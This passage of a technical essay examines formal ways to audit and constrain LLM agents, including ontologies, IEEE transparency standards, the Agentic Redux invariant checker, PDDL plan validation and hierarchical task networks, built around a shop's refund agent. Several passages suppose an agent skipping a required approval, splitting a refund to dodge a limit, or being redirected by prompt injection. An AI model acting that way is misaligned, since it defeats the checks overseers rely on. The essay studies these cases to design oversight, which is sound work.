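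There is even less evidence that 1872.1 is being used. In 2017 the working group planned a public repository of example tasks and two pilot control systems, one of them in manufacturing. More than two years after the standard's publication, nobody appears to have published an account of a robot that runs on it, a conformity test for it, or an investigation that relied on it. A guide to practical implementations is still in progress, with completion projected for December 2026 according to the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Industry Activities*. The standard may yet find users, but so far it provides no evidence that a task ontology makes machines easier to audit.

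Better evidence comes from KnowRob, a knowledge base written in Prolog that robots consult while they work. It is a research system, and Vieira da Silva and colleagues note that it does not follow any standard. *Robotic world models* describes its use on several robots that pick up and place objects indoors. According to *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (2023), robots have used KnowRob's current version to make pizza, run chemical experiments and set tables.

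KnowRob's logs, the part relevant to auditing, combine raw sensor data, the history of motor commands, the objects the robot detected, and notes on what the robot was doing and why. The notes use terms from SOMA, an ontology of everyday activities, so a program can search for every time the robot grasped a cup instead of searching through motor positions. The shop could label its tool calls in the same way and search for every large refund without an approval, even if two payment systems recorded refunds in different formats. An auditor searching KnowRob would have to filter out activities that the robot only observed, simulated or read about, because KnowRob stores them alongside those it carried out. The auditor would also need to check the robot's recorded reasons against the rest of the log, because they could be wrong.

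*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further. Its setting was a laboratory version of a factory job in which a person and a robot inspected the cases of computer drives together. The system records each run's cost, duration and number of tasks. For each property, it finds the narrowest interval that contains a chosen share of past runs. It labels values outside that interval atypical, and one atypical value makes the whole run atypical. If most of the shop's large refunds took five tool calls, the coffee machine refund, with four, would stand out even though nobody had written a rule about approvals.

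The system then retrieves a comparison of two runs from the ontology, and a language model rewrites it for a human reader because texts generated directly from an ontology tend to be wordy and hard to follow. The model's versions were shorter and scored better on a readability measure, while staying close to the originals in meaning. Those measures can't establish whether a reader would understand a run correctly, and an auditor would still want the underlying records in case the model left something out.

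All this work uses the ontology to organise the log. A shop could label its tool calls with ontology terms and leave all six instructions in prose.

### Transparency without a task language

Another IEEE standard, IEEE 7001-2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems, addresses auditors much more directly. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft of it in *IEEE P7001*, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) confirms that IEEE has since ratified it. The standard covers robots and software, including chatbots and systems that recommend loans, so it could apply to the refund agent.

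The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's actions, in a form the recipient can understand. Because people need different things, it names five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the highest achievable level. Each level above 0 has a requirement, and an assessor decides whether the system demonstrably meets it. A company can use the scales to assess a finished product or to set targets before building one.

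A user might need a simple answer to "why did you do that?" At the lowest level, a certifier needs documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system, including a technical specification. At higher levels, the certifier may also need the source code. An investigator needs to know what led up to an accident and, ideally, how the system reached its decision. Winfield and colleagues consider a recorder like an aircraft's "black box" essential for this.

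None of this prescribes a language for tasks. The drafters wanted requirements that apply equally to hand-written control programs and machine learning, so they specified what each group must be able to find out and let the designer choose how to provide it. The shop could aim for a high level for investigators with prose instructions, saved prompts and a complete log. Even with a flawless ontology, it would score 0 if nobody outside the company had access to the ontology.

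The requirements are qualitative, so two assessors may disagree about whether an explanation is "meaningful", which cannot happen when a program evaluates a formula. The drafters also set the higher levels beyond what was good practice at the time, and some of those levels depended on unfinished research. The worked examples assess fictional systems, so they show how an assessment would run but not whether it would help in a real investigation.

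### Agentic Redux

In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (June 2026), Aaron Sterling proposed a way to build a running system of AI agents from an ontology. He called the design Agentic Redux, after Redux, a popular tool for web pages in which all changes pass through one central store. First, an expert describes the field using Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), an upper ontology with roots in medicine and biology.

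Three of BFO's terms matter most here. An independent continuant is a thing that has its own qualities and relations, such as a patient or, for the shop, an order. A process is something that happens to such a thing over time, such as a refund. A role is an optional property that depends on something outside its bearer. For example, Ana is a manager, but she would still be the same person if she stopped being one.

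A language model then derives the agents' jobs. For every process, it lists the information that the process reads or writes. It groups processes whose lists largely overlap, and each group becomes a role that can see only the information on its list. The model also derives invariants, conditions that must always hold, from the policy rules in the ontology and from whatever must be true before each process can occur. "No item has more than one refund" would be an invariant for the shop. Sterling has the expert do the first step because, in the studies he cites, language models are worse than people at creating ontologies but better at reasoning over finished ones.

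When the system runs, each change goes through the same cycle:

1. An agent reads its share of the current state and proposes an action.
2. A central component, the meta-agent, computes the state that the action would produce. Despite its name, it is an ordinary program that doesn't consult a language model.
3. The meta-agent tests the invariants one by one against that new state.
4. If they all hold, it adopts the new state. At the first failure, it rejects the proposal or refers it to a person, and the old state remains in force.
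5. In every case, it adds one entry to a ledger.

The design addresses errors that no single agent could notice. Suppose the shop has one agent for complaints and another for returned goods, and both handle the coffee machine at the same moment. Each sees no earlier refund and decides to pay. With a meta-agent, the second proposal fails because it would produce a state with two refunds for one item. Sterling developed the design for a similar problem, the billing of drug tests in Arizona. In his example, a patient with more than 90 days of abstinence has a detailed test on 23 March and fails a quick screening test on 26 March. The relapse moves him to a category that allows only one detailed test in seven days, so a second test that would have been covered before is no longer covered. A billing agent with three-day-old information would wrongly treat it as covered.

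Two theorems support the design. Write I for the list of invariants, and `s ⊨ I` for "state s satisfies all of them". The theorem on invariants then amounts to:

```
if  s₀ ⊨ I  and  s is reachable from s₀,  then  s ⊨ I
```

The proof goes step by step from the starting state s₀. Only an approved proposal can change the state, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only after testing the state it would produce. So if the invariants hold before a step, they also hold after it. This is true whatever the language models propose, even if someone has manipulated them through prompt injection.

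The ledger theorem guarantees that each decision adds exactly one entry, that nothing else adds any, and that no later step changes an entry. Each entry contains the proposed action, the time and the outcome. For a refusal or referral, it also includes the failed invariant and the reason. It need not contain what the model read, so the shop would have to record the customer's claim about Ana separately.

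An invariant in this system can refer only to the current state, not to the past. To enforce instruction 3, the shop would store approvals in the state and require every refund over €100 to have an approval for the same item. This must hold as soon as the refund appears in the state, so the approval has to be there by then. Checking the invariant repeatedly therefore enforces the order of steps, which an ontology can't do.

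Both theorems would hold equally well without an ontology, using a list of invariants that the shop's owner wrote by hand and a programmer turned into code. The ontology helps people find the right invariants. Sterling gives two working examples of this but does not compare it with other ways of finding them. The theorems also do not cover the step in which a language model turns the ontology into code. If the model leaves out a rule, the meta-agent will preserve only the remaining ones. As a check, Sterling suggests following the patient or the order from start to finish and asking, at each change, whether the invariants block everything an expert would forbid.

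The guarantees also cover only the recorded state. The surrounding software has to report outside events correctly, because a payment that the bank made but the software never recorded would not violate any invariant. In the version with a human supervisor, the supervisor can approve a change that breaks an invariant. The ledger records the decision, but from then on the guarantee holds only if all the supervisor's decisions preserved the invariants.

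Sterling explicitly treats badly specified invariants as out of scope. The system will enforce such an invariant and misbehave in the real world. For example, if the shop's invariant left out approvals by phone, the meta-agent would refuse the coffee machine refund even if Ana had approved it by phone.

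## Planning-domain languages

Planning-domain languages describe a task by giving each action a precondition and effects. They can specify what changes when an agent asks for an approval, whereas an ontology can define an approval but not these changes. A program called a planner searches the actions for a sequence that leads from the starting facts to the goal. A validator is a much simpler program that checks a sequence proposed by someone else, so it is suited to overseeing a language model, which can propose plans by itself.

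### STRIPS

The approach comes from robotics. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a program that made plans for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. It stored the world as a set of logical statements and gave each action a precondition and two lists. Pushing object k from place m to place n looks like this:

```
push(k, m, n)
  precondition:  the robot is at m, and k is at m
  delete list:   the robot is at m;  k is at m
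  add list:      the robot is at n;  k is at n
```

To apply the action, the program checks the precondition, removes the statements on the delete list and adds those on the add list. Every other statement stays as it was. This convention was a response to the frame problem, which is that a logical description must also cover everything an action leaves unchanged. An older system needed a separate axiom to state that objects stay put when the robot moves. In a technical note of the previous year, also titled *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) listed only what an action changes. The drawback is that a forgotten effect goes unnoticed. If a refund also ends the customer's warranty and nobody writes that down, the model still lists the warranty as valid in every later state.

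Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an action's description, which changes a list of statements when applied, from the routine that moves the robot and changes the world. An auditor has to make the same distinction.

### The refund agent in PDDL

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined the Planning Domain Definition Language for a competition, so that researchers could compare planners on the same problems. PDDL splits a task into two files. The domain file contains whatever stays the same from case to case: the types of object, the predicates (properties and relations that can be true or false) and the actions. Here is one for the shop, in which names with a question mark are variables:

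```
(define (domain shop)
  (:requirements :adl)
  (:types customer order item)
  (:predicates
    (verified ?c - customer)   (placed ?c - customer ?o - order)
    (opened ?o - order)        (part-of ?i - item ?o - order)
    (large ?i - item)          (approved ?i - item)
    (refunded ?i - item))

  (:action verify
    :parameters   (?c - customer)
    :effect       (verified ?c))

  (:action look-up
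    :parameters   (?c - customer ?o - order)
    :precondition (and (verified ?c) (placed ?c ?o))
    :effect       (opened ?o))

  (:action ask-approval
    :parameters   (?i - item)
    :effect       (approved ?i))

  (:action refund
    :parameters   (?c - customer ?o - order ?i - item)
    :precondition (and (verified ?c) (placed ?c ?o)
                       (opened ?o) (part-of ?i ?o)
                       (imply (large ?i) (approved ?i))
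                       (not (refunded ?i)))
    :effect       (refunded ?i)))
```

Instruction 1 is now a precondition of `look-up`. The `imply` line covers instructions 2 and 3, and the last precondition covers instruction 4. Because `approved` applies to a specific item, approval for a coffee machine can't count as approval for a laptop, which was possible in the simple temporal formula. The basic language has no numbers, so whoever prepares the case has to compare the price with €100 to decide whether to mark the item as `large`. Instructions 5 and 6 are missing.

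The problem file describes one case:

```
(define (problem coffee-machine)
  (:domain shop)
  (:objects c5512 - customer  o880 - order  machine - item)
  (:init (placed c5512 o880) (part-of machine o880) (large machine))
  (:goal (refunded machine)))
```

The machine may have been refunded earlier even though this file doesn't list a refund. Like Prolog, PDDL by default treats any fact that isn't listed as false (the closed-world assumption), so `(not (refunded machine))` holds. Some omissions are easy to notice. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem in which a language model left out the connection between two places. The file was grammatical, but no truck could move, so the planner found no plan. If the shop's file leaves out an earlier refund, the planner still finds a plan, and the customer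 is refunded twice.

Whoever wrote the goal `(refunded machine)` also decided that this customer should get a refund. The shop had left that decision open, and "be generous" was meant to help with it. The planner works out only how to reach the goal.

### Checking the coffee machine plan

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, give a standard definition of a valid plan. Leaving aside rules about the whole run, a plan with actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁ is valid if:

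```
s₀ = I                       it starts in the initial state
sᵢ ⊨ Pre(aᵢ)                 each action's precondition holds when its turn comes
sᵢ₊₁ = result of aᵢ in sᵢ     each action changes the state as described
sₙ ⊨ G                       the goal holds in the last state
```

A validator checks these conditions in order. For the coffee machine, the initial state contains three facts: the customer placed order 880, the order includes the machine, and the refund is large.

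| Action | What the validator tests | Fact added |
|---|---|---|
| `verify c5512` | Nothing | `(verified c5512)` |
| `look-up c5512 o880` | The customer is verified and placed the order | `(opened o880)` |
| `ask-approval machine` | Nothing | `(approved machine)` |
| `refund c5512 o880 machine` | The customer is verified and placed the order; the order is open and contains the machine; the machine is large, so it needs approval, and has it; no earlier refund | `(refunded machine)` |

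The last state contains the goal, so the plan is valid. Removing the third row leaves verify, look up, refund, which matches the log the bookkeeper found. The validator rejects that plan at `refund` because the state contains `(large machine)` but not `(approved machine)`.

The best-known validator is VAL, built for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) explain that in its simplest mode VAL reports only that a plan has failed. Because a long precondition can fail on one detail, they added a function that names the facts that would have to change. By their rules, the advice for the coffee machine is to make `(approved machine)` true or `(large machine)` false. Either change would satisfy the precondition, but an agent that acted on the second might split the payment into two small refunds.

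Validation proves that the agent can carry out the plan in the model and that the plan reaches the goal, but not that the model matches how the shop works. In this domain, for instance, a manager always approves a request, because `ask-approval` has no other effect.

### Assumptions that fail outside the model

Ordinary PDDL planning relies on four assumptions, all of which can hold for a small refund system.

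| Assumption | When it holds for the shop | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The problem file gives the true starting state | The order database lists every refund | A colleague paid the customer in cash |
| Each action has exactly its listed effects | *Look up* opens the order | The manager refuses, or the payment times out |
| Nothing else changes the facts | One agent handles the case | Another agent refunds the machine between two steps |
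| The domain file lists every action | The agent has only its five tools | The agent has a web browser or can run its own code |

Repeated checking prevents some of these failures. After each tool call, the harness can read the actual state, treat it as a new initial state and validate the remaining steps. If the manager refuses, `(approved machine)` is missing, so the planned refund fails the check before any money moves. The designer can also include outside events in the model, as Howey, Long and Fox do in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, but only events the designer has foreseen.

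A domain file that omits some actions can still be used to check a given plan, as long as it describes the plan's actions correctly, but the omissions undermine any claim about what the agent could never do. A complete file is especially hard to write for office and web agents, because every button on every page is a possible action and nobody has written down what most of them change.

Nobody can list every condition that even a familiar action depends on, a difficulty philosophers call the qualification problem. The 1998 manual partly addressed this by letting authors forbid planners to use an action outside the standard situations in which they knew it worked.

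### Rules about the whole run

A precondition tests only the current state. The 1998 version of PDDL also had safety constraints, such as a rule that a software agent must not delete files without a backup. A plan could break a constraint partway through as long as the constraint held at the end, so a refund approved only after it was issued would have passed. The 2000 competition used a smaller language without safety constraints. *PDDL papers*, a history kept by ICAPS, the main planning conference, explains that the organisers dropped features that the competition had not used.

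Rules came back in a stricter form with PDDL3. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added trajectory constraints, which apply to the whole sequence of states. They intended them partly for legal requirements and operating procedures, which an agent must respect although nothing physically stops it from breaking them. The shop might write:

```
(:constraints (and
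  (sometime-before (refunded machine) (approved machine))
  (at-most-once    (refunded machine))))
```

The first constraint requires a state with an approval before any state with a refund. The second resembles instruction 4 but doesn't enforce it. PDDL3's constraints are about states rather than actions, and `at-most-once` allows one unbroken stretch of states in which a fact is true. `(refunded machine)` stays true after the first refund, so a second refund continues the same stretch and satisfies the constraint. Only the precondition in the domain file prevents the double payment. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* proposes constraints on actions, which would let the shop count refunds directly.

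PDDL3 can accommodate even instruction 5, because an author can mark a condition as a preference and set a penalty for plans that don't meet it. The shop could treat failing to give the buyer of a very late parcel a full refund as equivalent to losing €50. A manager could then see and dispute that figure, which "be generous" doesn't provide. But someone has to define "very late" and choose the €50, and the penalty is all or nothing, so a 95% refund would be penalized as much as no refund.

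Howey and colleagues handled such goals differently when they planned operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2. They wrote that some goals are "technical, political, ambiguous, prioritized, secretive or changeable", and that no planning language can express them. People therefore wrote the plans, and VAL checked that the lander could execute them. The same split would work for the refund agent. The language model would interpret the prose instruction "be generous" and propose the steps, and the validator would check them against instructions 1 to 4.

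### The cost of finding a plan and of checking one

Forty facts that can each be true or false give 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

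Bylander's argument for the memory limit uses a recursive search. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state A to state B, a program tries every state as the halfway point and runs the same check on each half. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so with 40 facts N is below 2⁴⁰, and 40 halvings reduce the check to a single step. The program stores only about 40 halfway points at once, but it may try a trillion candidates for each.

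The planning problem remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. It becomes easier if actions only add facts, because each useful step must then add a new fact, so 40 facts allow at most 40 useful steps. Actions in the shop's domain only add facts, but this would change if approvals could expire.

Planners often do well in practice. Jiang and colleagues ran the planner Fast Downward on generated problems with up to 40 objects and kept about 460,000 that it solved within fixed limits on time and memory. In the group with the most objects, the median plan had more than 80 steps. But an auditor can't rely on such results when a planner must show that no plan exists, because that requires ruling out every possibility.

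Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, no matter who wrote it or how. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, note that a program can verify a plan in polynomial time if the plan's length is polynomial. Jiang and colleagues tested two models from around the start of 2026 on delivery problems without a planner's help. Claude 4.6 solved 56.1% of the problems and GPT-5.2 solved 42.3%. A validator would have caught the failed plans before execution.

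Each extension of PDDL makes planning harder, and some make checking harder too:

- **Trajectory constraints.** Many planners don't handle them directly, so a compiler first turns them into ordinary facts and preconditions. For `sometime-before`, it adds a fact that records that an approval has occurred and makes that fact a precondition of any action that would bring about a refund. Most compilers first write out every action for every combination of objects. With 1,000 customers, 1,000 orders and 1,000 items, `refund` alone has a billion combinations. Mantenoglou and colleagues avoid this step, and their compiled files are orders of magnitude shorter.
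- **Numbers.** Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, added numbers and durations, so the shop could replace `large` with a test on the price. Numbers can make the set of states infinite, and a search for a plan that doesn't exist may then never end. Fox and Long acknowledged that their language could describe more than the planners of the day could solve.
- **Time.** Durations let the shop specify that an approval takes a day. *Complexity of Timeline-Based Planning over Dense Temporal Domains* (2018) examines a related formalism in which events can occur at any instant. No program can decide in general whether a plan exists there, and a restricted version still needs exponential memory.
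- **Continuous change.** Fox and Long (2006), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, extended the language to quantities that change smoothly, such as a battery's charge. To confirm that Beagle 2's battery never fell below its minimum, VAL had to solve differential equations, and it could do so only for certain classes of them.
- **Uncertainty.** If a manager may refuse, the plan needs a branch for each answer. Ten yes-or-no outcomes can produce 1,024 different runs, and a validator has to check them all. If the agent also can't observe which facts hold, deciding whether a guaranteed plan exists takes exponential memory in the worst case.

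The refund agent needs little of this. A program outside the planner can compare the price with €100, and the harness can check again after a refusal.

### What an auditor can ask

In a valid plan, the auditor can explain each step by what later steps need. The agent verified the customer because `look-up` requires it, and asked for approval because `refund` requires it for a large item. A program can find these links by matching effects to preconditions. It can also find steps without a reason. Suppose the plan opens another of the customer's orders, number 612, before refunding the machine. The plan is still valid because the extra step breaks no precondition, but no later step depends on it, so the auditor can ask why the agent opened that order. These reasons come from the plan's structure, so they hold even if something else led the language model to propose the steps.

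The auditor can also ask about runs that haven't happened, by giving the planner a forbidden state as its goal:

```
(:goal (and (refunded machine) (not (approved machine))))
```

No plan reaches this goal in the shop's domain. Only `refund` can make `refunded` true, it requires approval as long as the machine is large, and no action changes `large` or withdraws an approval. If the shop gave the agent a tool for correcting wrong prices, which can make a large item small, the planner would find a plan: verify the customer, look up the order, correct the price, refund. An auditor could not find this loophole in the logs until somebody had used it. The planner's result covers only the starting state in the problem file, so the auditor would have to run the planner again for other kinds of order.

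Whether the planner's answer holds also depends on what the preconditions describe. Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what is possible, but the shop's file also includes its policy. The real refund tool pays €140 with or without an approval unless a gateway stops it. If a gateway enforces every precondition, the planner's answer applies to the actual system, but if the rules exist only in the agent's prompt, it applies only to an agent that follows them. To find out what an agent could do by breaking the rules, the auditor should delete every precondition that no software enforces and run the planner again. If the agent is constrained only by its prompt, the planner will then find a forbidden plan that consists of a single refund step.

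## Hierarchical task networks

In the shop's planning domain, any sequence of actions that respects the preconditions and reaches the goal is a valid plan. A hierarchical task network (HTN) is stricter, because a plan is valid only if it follows from the procedures that the network's author wrote for carrying out the task. Programs such as NOAH (1975) and Nonlin (1977) planned this way long before *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) analysed what such planners can and can't do. The paper uses a house to illustrate the difference between a goal and a task. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it doesn't accomplish the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to express as a goal because the traveller ends up where she started.

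### Tasks, methods and the refund tree

A primitive task is an action the agent can execute directly, with preconditions and effects as in PDDL. For the shop, these are the tool calls. A compound task, such as "handle a refund request", must first be broken down into subtasks. A method describes one way to do so. It specifies when it applies, what the subtasks are, and which subtasks must come before others (the ordering constraints). In a totally ordered network, every method puts its subtasks in one fixed sequence. In a partially ordered network, some subtasks can come in any order or overlap.

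The shop needs three compound tasks and four methods:

```
Task            Method         Applies if              Subtasks, in order
handle-refund   standard       always                  open-case, pay, message
open-case       check-first    always                  verify, look up
pay             small-refund   price is €100 or less   refund
pay             large-refund   price is over €100      ask approval, refund
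```

A planner starts with `handle-refund` and keeps replacing compound tasks with the subtasks of a suitable method until only primitive tasks remain. For the coffee machine, this produces a tree whose leaves, read from top to bottom, are the plan:

```
handle-refund
├── open-case
│   ├── verify          customer 5512
│   └── look up         order 880
├── pay                 (by large-refund)
│   ├── ask approval    coffee machine
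│   └── refund          coffee machine, €140
└── message             customer 5512
```

### Executable steps that no method allows

A PDDL validator accepts a plan that also opens order 612, the customer's unrelated purchase, because the agent can execute every step. The network rules out this plan because `open-case` opens only the order the request concerns, and no other method contains a *look up* step. The shop didn't have to foresee this intrusion or write a rule against it.

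The network also rules out splitting the €140 into two smaller payments, because neither method for `pay` contains two refunds. The log the bookkeeper found doesn't fit the network either. It contains no call to *ask approval*, so it matches only `small-refund`, which doesn't apply to a €140 machine.

Method authors can use this strictness deliberately. Erol and colleagues describe a planner that considers driving to New York for someone without a driver's licence. Learning to drive and getting a licence would make the plan executable, but the method's author may find that absurd. She can write the method to allow driving only for people who already have a licence.

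The tree also shows a reason for every step. The agent opened order 880 as part of `open-case`, which was part of handling the refund. In a PDDL plan, an auditor can explain a step only by showing that a later step or the goal depends on it. Nothing depends on the final message to the customer, so a planner whose goal is `(refunded machine)` would leave it out. The shop's method includes the message because the shop wants customers to know what happened. These are the method author's reasons, though, not necessarily the language model's.

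### What a program can decide

A tool log contains only the leaves of the tree. To check it against the network, a program has to find a set of methods that produces exactly those leaves. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) calls this problem plan verification and distinguishes it from plan existence, the question of whether the network has any executable plan. An auditor needs plan existence to answer questions about runs that haven't happened, such as whether any permitted run could refund a large item without approval.

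Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine for every network whether a plan exists. The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that generate strings of symbols. A method works much like one of these rules, since it replaces one task with several. A network can therefore include two compound tasks that each generate a string from a different grammar, with preconditions that force them to produce the same symbols in turn. The network has a plan only if both grammars can generate the same string, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars.

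The problem is semi-decidable, so a thorough search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. An auditor usually wants to confirm that no forbidden run exists, and a search for such a run may never finish if there is none.

A program can always finish verifying a plan, but this can take a very long time. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that plan verification is NP-complete. For such problems, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The result holds even if the program already knows that the steps are executable, and even if the tasks have no preconditions or effects.

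The proof encodes vertex cover, the problem of choosing a limited number of points in a graph so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Each line becomes a task that an action for either of its end points can accomplish. Matching the actions in the log to these tasks then amounts to solving the vertex cover problem.

The difficulty comes from partial order, which lets the steps of different tasks mix. In a totally ordered network, the steps of each task form an unbroken stretch of the log, and a program can parse the log in polynomial time, much as a compiler parses source code. The table gives the results for networks without variables:

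| Network | Does any plan exist? | Does this log follow from the network? |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| No task can contain itself, directly or through its subtasks | Decidable | NP-complete |
| Totally ordered | Decidable in exponential time | Polynomial time |

The shop's network has both restrictions. For a given customer and item, it allows only two sequences of tool calls, so a program can compare the log with each. The shop can avoid the hard cases even if its agent handles fifty requests at once and their steps mix, because each call includes a customer, an order or an item. A program can first use those details to sort the log into separate requests.

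An agent can also make verification easier by recording its decomposition as it works. The record has to be complete, because Behnke and colleagues found that verification can remain NP-complete even when the plan comes with some decomposition information. If the record names the method used for every compound task and matches every tool call to a subtask, a program only has to check those choices. A false record would fail the check, so verification doesn't depend on the agent reporting accurately.

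### What a network can express

Another way to compare planning languages is to treat each plan as a word and ask which sets of words a language can describe. In *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (2016), Höller, Behnke and colleagues show that basic STRIPS can't describe some very small sets, such as the set whose only plan is one action repeated exactly three times, because repeating an action changes nothing after the first time. If the shop wanted a procedure of exactly three identical reminders, basic STRIPS couldn't distinguish the state after one reminder from the state after three. An HTN can require all three reminders with a single method that has three subtasks.

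Without recursion, HTNs can describe any finite set of plans but no infinite set. Recursive, totally ordered networks generate the context-free languages, so they can express rules about matching pairs nested to any depth, such as requiring the agent to close every order it opens, most recent first. The finite automata that check temporal-logic formulas can't enforce this rule for unlimited depths, because their fixed number of states limits how many open orders they can track.

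Partial order lets networks describe more sets of logs. For example, suppose a recursive task adds one *look up*, one *refund* and one *message* each time, and all the calls can happen in any order. It allows exactly the logs in which the three calls are equally frequent, a set that no context-free grammar can describe. In *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues proved that the languages of networks without preconditions and effects form a class strictly between the context-free and context-sensitive languages. Few companies need this much expressive power for their procedures, and the shop would give up fast verification to get it.

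### HDDL and behaviour trees

For decades, HTN planners had no common input language. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019), by Höller, Behnke and colleagues, reports that almost none of them could even parse problems written for another system. The same researchers proposed the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language in *HDDL* (2019). It extends PDDL, so the shop could keep the actions in its existing domain file and add compound tasks and methods:

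```
(:method large-refund
  :parameters       (?c - customer ?o - order ?i - item)
  :task             (pay ?c ?o ?i)
  :precondition     (large ?i)
  :ordered-subtasks (and (ask-approval ?i)
                         (refund ?c ?o ?i)))
```

*Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina et al., 2025) calls HDDL the most widely adopted standard because many planners support it. A common format lets an auditor check the shop's procedures with software that doesn't come from the shop's supplier.

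Robots more often run behaviour trees, a hierarchical notation that began in computer games. A behaviour tree controls the robot while it acts instead of producing a plan beforehand. Each node reports success, failure or "still running" to the node above it. A sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first failure. A fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds. The refund procedure would look like this:

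```
sequence
├── verify
├── look up
├── fallback
│   ├── is the price €100 or less?
│   └── ask approval
├── refund
└── message
```

If the manager refuses, the fallback node fails and the sequence stops before the refund. The shop doesn't have to model the effects of any action to get this behaviour, but it also can't use a planner to find out what else the agent might do.

The same diagram can mean different things in different software. Suppose the refund succeeds but the message fails. When the tree runs again, some software resumes at *message*, while other software restarts at *verify* and pays the customer again unless the refund tool prevents it. *Behavior Trees in Action* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2020), a study of open-source robotics code, found that the language isn't fully specified and that projects extend it, sometimes for a single tree. An auditor therefore needs to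 know which software ran the tree, a dependence that a formal language should remove.

### A plan before the first tool call

HTN planners can also direct the tools that language models use. *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026) describes a system in which a model receives the goal, calls an HTN planner once, and passes the finished plan to a separate program that makes the tool calls. An ordinary agent needs N + 1 model calls for N tool calls, while this system needs two however long the plan is. An expert can inspect the plan before the program makes any tool calls.

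Jacopin and colleagues tested their approach on a search for drug targets that queries eight biological databases. Three runs of one stored plan for breast cancer made the same eight calls in the same order. Any program that replays a stored plan should do the same, and they didn't run a model-driven agent for comparison. In a simulated laboratory, plans for preparing DNA samples had up to 611 actions, and every action succeeded.

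The plan contains placeholders for values that the tools will return later, such as the first gene in a list of results, so the expert approves the steps without seeing the data. This may be acceptable for biological research, but a manager who approved "refund [amount]" would be agreeing to a refund of any size. The shop also couldn't finish its plan before the first tool call, because the choice between `small-refund` and `large-refund` depends on a price that the agent learns from *look up*. It would have to plan `open-case` first and `pay` afterwards.

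### Who writes the methods

The main objection to HTNs is that someone has to write the methods in advance. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, call the need for a complete and correct set of methods a "major stumbling block". For example, if a manager refuses the coffee machine refund, the shop's network has no method for what to do next. The shop could add one, but it would also need others for exchanges, lost parcels and customers who ask for a voucher instead.

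Language models might do this work. Puerta-Merino and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,270 planning problems in English and asked for PDDL and HDDL versions. Only 20.3% of the PDDL and 1.3% of the HDDL had valid syntax. The HDDL task was harder because the English descriptions didn't mention a hierarchy, so the model had to invent one. These results are weak evidence about current models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was already old, the test allowed no corrections, and models have written mostly grammatical PDDL on another benchmark. A more lasting problem is that a planner can accept a faulty method. In one of their examples, a method for moving a block to the table omitted the step of taking it off the stack, and the planner still found a plan.

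*ChatHTN* (2025) describes a more modest use of a language model, in which the planner uses the methods it has and queries ChatGPT for a decomposition only when none applies. Each compound task has a list of intended effects. To check ChatGPT's answer, the planner inserts a verifier task after the proposed steps. This is a dummy action whose preconditions are the intended effects, so if the steps didn't achieve them, the action can't run and the planner rejects the proposal.

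Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended the planner so that it turns each successful answer into a reusable method. Starting with the intended effect, it works backwards through the steps, removing the conditions each step achieves and adding those it requires. Suppose the shop has no method for `pay`, and the model proposes *ask approval* and then *refund*. The refund requires an open order, a verified customer and, for a large item, an approval. The planner removes the approval because *ask approval* supplies it. The remaining conditions become the new method's preconditions, and variables replace the coffee machine and the customer.

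This method is correct in the sense that it always produces a refund. But it also asks a manager to approve a €12 refund, which contradicts instruction 2. The verifier misses this because it checks only the effects, and a needless approval doesn't prevent them. A harmful shortcut could also pass if the actions' own preconditions didn't forbid it. Checking only effects allows any route to the goal, as PDDL does, although the shop chose an HTN to limit the routes.

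In the experiments, one hand-written method was removed at a time, and GPT-4 Turbo, another older model, filled the gap. With learning, the system made fewer queries and solved at least as many problems. Success was low when the top-level method was missing, because the model then had to write the entire plan at once. The learned methods were also narrow. From a rescue of two survivors, the system learned a method that applied only to exactly two. Similarly, a method learned from an order with two faulty items would not cover an order with three, so the system would need a new one.

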